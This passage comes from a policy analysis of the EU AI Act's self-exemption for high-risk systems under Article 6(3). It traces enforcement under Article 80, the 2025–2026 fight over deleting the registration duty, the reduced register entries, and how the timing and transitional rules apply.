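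Article 80, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 80* page, keeps the later checks from the September 2023 draft. One of them requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate an exempted system when it has "sufficient reason" to consider the system high-risk. The article does not define sufficient reason, but a complaint, a newspaper investigation or an odd entry in the EU database could presumably qualify. The authority must base its evaluation on the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, so the guidelines will have more influence than their non-binding status suggests.

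If the authority finds that the system is high-risk and orders the provider to comply, the provider has to correct every such system it has made available in the EU. If the system is in use in other member states, the authority informs them and the Commission. If the provider does not take adequate corrective action in time, the authority can take the measures in Article 79, which include restricting the system or withdrawing it from the market.

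Fines still depend on a missed deadline or a misclassification meant to circumvent the high-risk requirements, so a provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time is not fined under this article. An authority that suspects bad faith will probably start with the provider's own documentation, so a careful assessment offers some protection even if its conclusion is wrong. The Commission's examples should make an honest mistake harder to claim, for instance if a company exempted a candidate-ranking tool after reading the "top 5" example.

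The 2026 amendments give some of this work to the Commission's AI Office. With certain exceptions, the Office will supervise systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, and systems embedded in very large online platforms. If a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office must reply within four months, saying whether it will.

Article 80 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the duties for Annex III systems begin only on 2 December 2027, so an authority can hardly order a provider to comply before then. Nobody has yet seen how strictly authorities will read the conditions or what they will accept as a sufficient reason.

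### Changing the conditions

Paragraphs 6 to 8 of Article 6 keep the limits agreed in 2023 on the Commission's power to amend the conditions by delegated act. Read literally, they give the Commission no clear power to tighten a condition by rewording it. The power to modify depends on evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, which is a reason to loosen a condition. If the condition on preparatory tasks turned out to exempt harmful software, the Commission could delete it, but every harmless indexing tool that relied on it would also lose the exemption. The Commission could instead narrow its interpretation of the condition in non-binding guidelines, and would probably try this first because deletion is drastic.

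Evidence for deleting a condition may also be hard to find. Providers keep their assessments until an authority asks for them, and the authority must first know about the system. A researcher or campaign group that suspected that a condition was exempting harmful systems would have to start with the public register.

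## Civil-society verdicts and the fight over registration

In 2023, EDRi and its partners asked the legislators to remove the exemption. By 2026 it was law, and they were fighting over the narrower question of whether anyone outside a company could find out that it had used the exemption. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International, calls Article 6(3) "a huge victory for industry lobbyists" but does not ask for its repeal. The groups complain that providers have wide discretion to exempt themselves and, since the 2026 amendments, have to disclose less when they do.

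### What a provider had to publish

Article 49(2) requires a provider that exempts its own system to register itself and the system in the EU database before marketing it. *Annex II*, the civil-liberties group Statewatch's copy of the register's contents, shows the original entry. Much of the entry was administrative, such as contact details, the system's trade name and whether it was still on sale. The provider also had to describe the system's purpose, name the condition it relied on for the exemption, briefly summarise its grounds, and list the member states where the system was available.

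The summary of grounds was probably the most useful part. The makers of a document indexer for recruiters and of a thinly disguised tool for ranking applicants could both claim an exemption for performing a "preparatory task". But if a company has to write that its tool indexes documents and does not compare applicants, a journalist can check that statement against its advertising, or ask recruiters what they see on their screens. The legislators seem to have had such readers in mind, since a recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents* calls for a free, public and machine-readable database with keyword search.

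Article 49(4) puts entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. These entries also leave out the exemption condition the provider relies on and the summary of grounds. Officials can see that a system exists and what it is for, but they have to ask the provider why it considers the system exempt.

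This is still slightly better than the Presidency's September 2023 draft, which would have left such systems out of the register altogether, though it makes no difference to an asylum seeker's lawyer. In terms of public scrutiny, the later fight over registration was mainly about areas such as hiring, education, credit and benefits.

### The Commission's case for deleting the duty

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act before its high-risk rules took effect. One amendment would abolish the registration duty for exempted systems. The Commission's brief justification was that these systems pose no significant risk, so registration would be "a disproportionate compliance burden". Providers would still have to document their assessments, and national authorities could still request them.

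This argument assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, and the register helps outsiders check whether they do. The authorities' right to request documents would also have been of little use by itself because, as EDRi points out, they would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves, and therefore whom to ask.

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment. It considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. But a shorter registration form was an obvious middle course between keeping the duty to register and deleting it, and the legislators later chose that option.

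The figure of about €100 per company comes from a table in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal. The Commission's staff started with 222,750 companies that use AI. They assumed that a third of these develop AI, a tenth of the developers provide high-risk systems, and a fifth of those providers could use the exemption. That leaves 1,485 companies. Each would spend 2.5 hours on registration at €40 an hour, which comes to €100 per company and €148,500 a year across the EU.

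The staff estimated the total savings from the AI amendments at between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, so abolishing this duty would have contributed at most about 0.05% of the total. The estimate for this duty is rough, because its percentages are assumptions and it allows for one registration per company, although a company with six exempt products would need six entries. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be about €1.5 million a year. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described the deletion as a relief for "a vast number of businesses", which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's figure of 1,485.

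*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), an analysis of the wider package by the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, criticises the package's savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided. The registration estimate is a good example, since it includes the provider's 2.5 hours but not the time an inspector would need to find the same system without a register.

The estimate also leaves out the burden of publicity, which may matter more to providers than the paperwork. Competitors, journalists and regulators can see from a public entry that a company sells AI for a sensitive use and believes the strict rules do not apply to it. A company could reasonably prefer to avoid that attention, but attracting it is part of the register's purpose.

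### Support and opposition

Industry supported the deletion, though it does not seem to have been a priority. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA backed it. The briefing may not cover every view, but the other business groups it mentions focused on other matters, such as the timing of the high-risk rules and the lack of technical standards.

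The opponents were more varied and included the consumer federation BEUC, the Standing Committee of European Doctors, and the EU's data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued Joint Opinion 1/2026 on 20 January 2026. According to Niestadt, both bodies supported the general aim of making the Act easier to implement but opposed deleting the registration duty. Their objection carries some weight because they did not oppose the Omnibus as a whole.

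EDRi opposed any removal of the registration requirement in Article 49(2). On 11 February, two days before Parliament's deadline for amendments, EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) announced a joint letter from 60 civil-society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals, which asked the legislators and the Commission to keep the requirement. In the announcement, EDRi argued that without registration, regulators would find it harder to identify risky systems, companies would save only about €100, and the Act could turn into "a form of self-regulation".

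The warning about self-regulation is somewhat overstated, since authorities would have kept their power to investigate a system and overrule its provider. But they would have had to hear about the system first, perhaps from a complaint or a newspaper. The argument about how much work was involved is stronger, because the Commission had called the burden disproportionate even though its own staff had estimated it at two and a half hours.

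EDRi had also changed its tactics since 2023, when it proposed no fallback. In February 2026, it still wanted legislators to reject the whole Omnibus, but it listed the changes they should make if they did not. Keeping the registration duty was high on that list, and a legislator who supported the rest of the package could agree to it.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, took a middle position. Niestadt reports that it broadly supported the AI proposal but did not want a provider's classification to remain purely internal. It called for a procedure for providers to register their classification or notify national authorities where necessary. This partly revived the notification that Parliament proposed in 2023 and then dropped, but the final law contains no similar procedure.

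The Council restored a simplified registration duty in its negotiating position of 13 March 2026. Parliament's two responsible committees did the same on 18 March, in a report they adopted by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. EDRi writes that the Commission's proposed deletion "did not survive the trilogue negotiations", but neither the Council nor the committees supported it when those negotiations began. EDRi gives civil society some of the credit. The dates are consistent with that, since the letter came a month before both votes, but the data protection authorities had objected earlier and may have influenced the governments as much.

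### What the legislators cut

The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May 2026, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July. Recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The regulation also simplifies registration by deleting two items from the entry. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists the remaining items.

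| Information in the entry | Original Act | Since the 2026 amendment | Law-enforcement and migration entries (not public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition relied on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summary of grounds | Yes | No | No |
| Whether the system is still on the market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member states where it is available | Yes | No | No |

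EDRi correctly reports that the negotiators removed the member states and "the reasons for the provider's self-exemption", but it does not mention that the provider still has to name the condition it relies on. With that information a researcher can, for example, count how many recruitment tools rely on the condition for preparatory tasks and pick out the ones whose stated purpose sounds like ranking. The researcher still cannot see how the provider justified its choice.

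Providers probably save very little time by omitting the summary, since they must write a full assessment anyway and could copy two or three sentences from it in minutes. The entry also has no separate field for profiling, so a provider might have used the summary to explain why its system does not profile anyone. Now it gives that explanation only in its internal documentation.

Removing the list of member states was easier to justify, because providers must keep their entries up to date and would have had to amend the list each time they entered a new country. But the removal affects authorities as well as campaigners. A Portuguese inspector who searches the register for exempt credit-scoring tools cannot tell from the entries which ones are on sale in Portugal. Exempt systems are now harder to locate than high-risk ones, whose providers must still list their member states.

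### When registration begins

The amendments postpone the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date may not apply to registration, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 applies it to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and the registration requirement in Article 49 is in Section 5. Read literally, the law has required providers to register exempted systems since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

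But the exemption itself is in Section 1. Until Article 6 applies to Annex III systems, a provider has no high-risk classification to be exempt from and no exemption condition to enter in the register. The more sensible reading is therefore that registration also begins in December 2027. The legislators could have avoided the question by naming Article 49 in the new timetable. The Commission estimates that registration would cost about €100, so a cautious company that launches an exempt tool before December 2027 could register it anyway, if the database is ready.

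The postponement also affects the filter through the Act's transitional rules. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. According to recital 39, this also covers later units of the same model. A company could launch a candidate-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it did not significantly change the design. It would not need to claim the exemption, for which the tool would not qualify.

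EDRi warns that the transitional rule gives providers an incentive to launch early. The concern is justified, though software companies may find it hard to go long without changing a product's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For private recruitment and credit software, the rule could at first keep a larger number of risky systems outside the high-risk regime than Article 6(3) does, because it does not require a system to be harmless.

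### EDRi's verdict and the law

The claim that lobbyists produced Article 6(3) is hard to test, and the June 2026 paper offers no evidence for it. Providers gained from the exemption, but the member states had their own reasons for wanting one, and DOT Europe's lobbying on profiling failed. The record better supports the claim that the result suits industry.

EDRi is right that a provider decides "unilaterally" that its system is exempt, although an authority can overrule the decision later. How much this matters will depend on how often authorities check these decisions, since the law does not require them to review new entries.

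EDRi said that authorities might not know who had opted out. It was describing the Commission's proposal, under which this would probably have been true. Under the adopted law, authorities can search the register, but they will find only providers that have registered. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, including failure to register. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose fines for breaches of any applicable provision.

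A provider can also stay out of the register by deciding that Annex III does not cover its system. A company that sells a CV organiser as general office software might take this view. It would then have no duty to register the system or to document an assessment under Article 6. An authority could disagree, but it would have no register entry to start from. This gap also existed under the Commission's original 2021 list, and EDRi's paper does not discuss it.

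EDRi's objection about public scrutiny is the best supported of its claims. Since the amendment, the public can see which condition a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks its system meets it. For policing and migration systems, the public can't see the condition or the reasoning.

There is one indirect way to obtain a provider's reasons for claiming the exemption. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can request documentation created under the Act when they need it for their work. This appears to include a provider's assessment of its own exemption. The request goes through the market surveillance authority, which EDRi criticises because it may cause delays and weaken independent oversight. A rejected job applicant who suspected that an exempt tool had in fact ranked the candidates could not make this request,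 but could ask an equality body to make it.
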